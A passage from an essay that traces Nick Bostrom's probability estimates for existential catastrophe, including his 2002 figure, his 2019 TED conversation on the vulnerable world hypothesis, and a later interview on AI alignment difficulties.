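Bostrom had planned to write a general book on existential risks, which would have been the natural place to revisit a figure for all the risks together. Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of him, *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), describes how that plan changed. Bostrom had sketched chapters on bioengineering, nanotechnology and other subjects, but many of these came to seem less compelling, while the chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence.

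Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom "rarely makes concrete predictions", and that he did not believe doomsday was imminent when he began to think about extinction in the 1990s. Khatchadourian compares Bostrom's interest in risk to an insurance agent's, and says Bostrom argues that even the smallest reduction in the chance of extinction has enormous value, "no matter how improbable extinction may be". Bostrom does make that argument, but a reader who knew only the profile might conclude that he thought the danger remote. The insurance comparison also fits poorly with his 2002 figure, because an agent would not insure a house on ordinary terms if he thought it had at least a 25% chance of burning down.

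In the same profile, Bostrom says the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future, which bears on the missing deadline. He compares it to a traveller whose position is hard to guess an hour into her journey, though we can be fairly sure she will have arrived after five hours. He suspects that the further ahead we look, the less likely it is that people will still be living roughly as they do now, and that they will instead have either become something much greater or perished. On this view, it could be reasonable to say how likely humanity is to fail without saying when. Khatchadourian does not report Bostrom applying the idea to the 25%, and it doesn't supply a number, because it leaves open how to divide the probability between those two outcomes.

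Second-hand reports online of his estimates from around this time are not very consistent. According to one, he put the risk of doom from AI at less than 50% in a lecture on the book. According to another, his estimate was below 20% in 2014. According to a listener's paraphrase of a later interview with the broadcaster Liv Boeree, his estimate had gone up, at least when he counted dangers beyond AI. Recollections like these are poor evidence for an exact number. Even if the first is accurate, it doesn't show that he had changed his mind, because "less than 50%" is an upper limit on the risk from AI alone, and the 25% is a lower limit on the risk from all hazards.

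### The question in 2019

Bostrom came closest to a direct answer in April 2019, in a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. *How civilization could destroy itself* (Bostrom, 2019) is about what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and we have no way to put a ball back.

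In the urn model, a small danger per invention builds up over many draws. If one ball in a hundred were black, 29 draws would give a 25% chance of at least one black ball. If one in a thousand were black, it would take 288. Calculating the probability requires knowing the share of black balls and the number of draws still to come, and Bostrom claimed to know neither. In the transcript on Amara, a subtitling site, Anderson asks whether there is a black ball in our future. Bostrom replies that it is hard to say. He thinks there might well be several, but there might also be golden balls that would protect us, and he doesn't know in which order they will come out.

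Bostrom did say that if we keep inventing we will eventually draw all the balls. But a black ball is fatal only if the world stays in what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which nobody can reliably stop a determined individual or prevent the worst conflicts between states. His statement is therefore not a forecast of near-certain doom. Humanity could leave that condition through constant surveillance and effective global governance, though he stressed that both would bring "massive risks". His 2002 list already included one of those risks, a "shriek" in which a repressive regime controls the world for good. Measures that make a bang less likely could therefore make a shriek more likely, and their effect on the total probability of existential disaster isn't obvious.

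Near the end, Anderson asked him how likely it was that we were doomed. Bostrom said that as individuals we seem to be doomed anyway, since we are all ageing, and that attaching a probability was "a little bit tricky". He said the answer depends on who "we" are, because an old person will probably die of natural causes before any catastrophe arrives, while a very young one might have a hundred years ahead. It also depends on what counts as devastation. His hypothesis covers disasters that fall short of an existential catastrophe, such as a billion deaths, and a different threshold gives a different probability. He finished by saying that Anderson could put him down as "a frightened optimist".

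So Bostrom declined to give a number only in a fairly narrow sense. Anderson had asked a loose question at the end of a light-hearted conversation, and Bostrom pointed out what it left unspecified. He didn't mention the 25% figure, say it was wrong, or call such probabilities meaningless. His two reasons wouldn't have stopped him from repeating it, because the 2002 paper already specifies whose future is at stake and how bad an outcome has to be. He could have said "for an existential disaster, at least a quarter" and met both of his own conditions. His objections apply better to the period, which the paper does leave out, since a person's remaining lifespan affects the answer only by setting a deadline.

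### "An unfortunate vindication"

Max Raskin spoke to Bostrom more recently in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, apparently in 2026, since Bostrom says he may watch the coming World Cup final. Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that the subjects he had spent his career on were now in the news. Bostrom answered that much of his work was about how things could go wrong, and that it was sad that "it still looks plausible". He would have preferred to be wrong, because the world would then be safer. He said that as AI comes closer, there do seem to be big difficulties with alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), and he called this "an unfortunate vindication".

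Raskin didn't ask for a probability, and Bostrom neither offered one nor mentioned the 25%. He felt that his worry about AI had been vindicated. Trouble with alignment should raise the estimate of existential disaster for anyone who had given little weight to badly programmed superintelligence.
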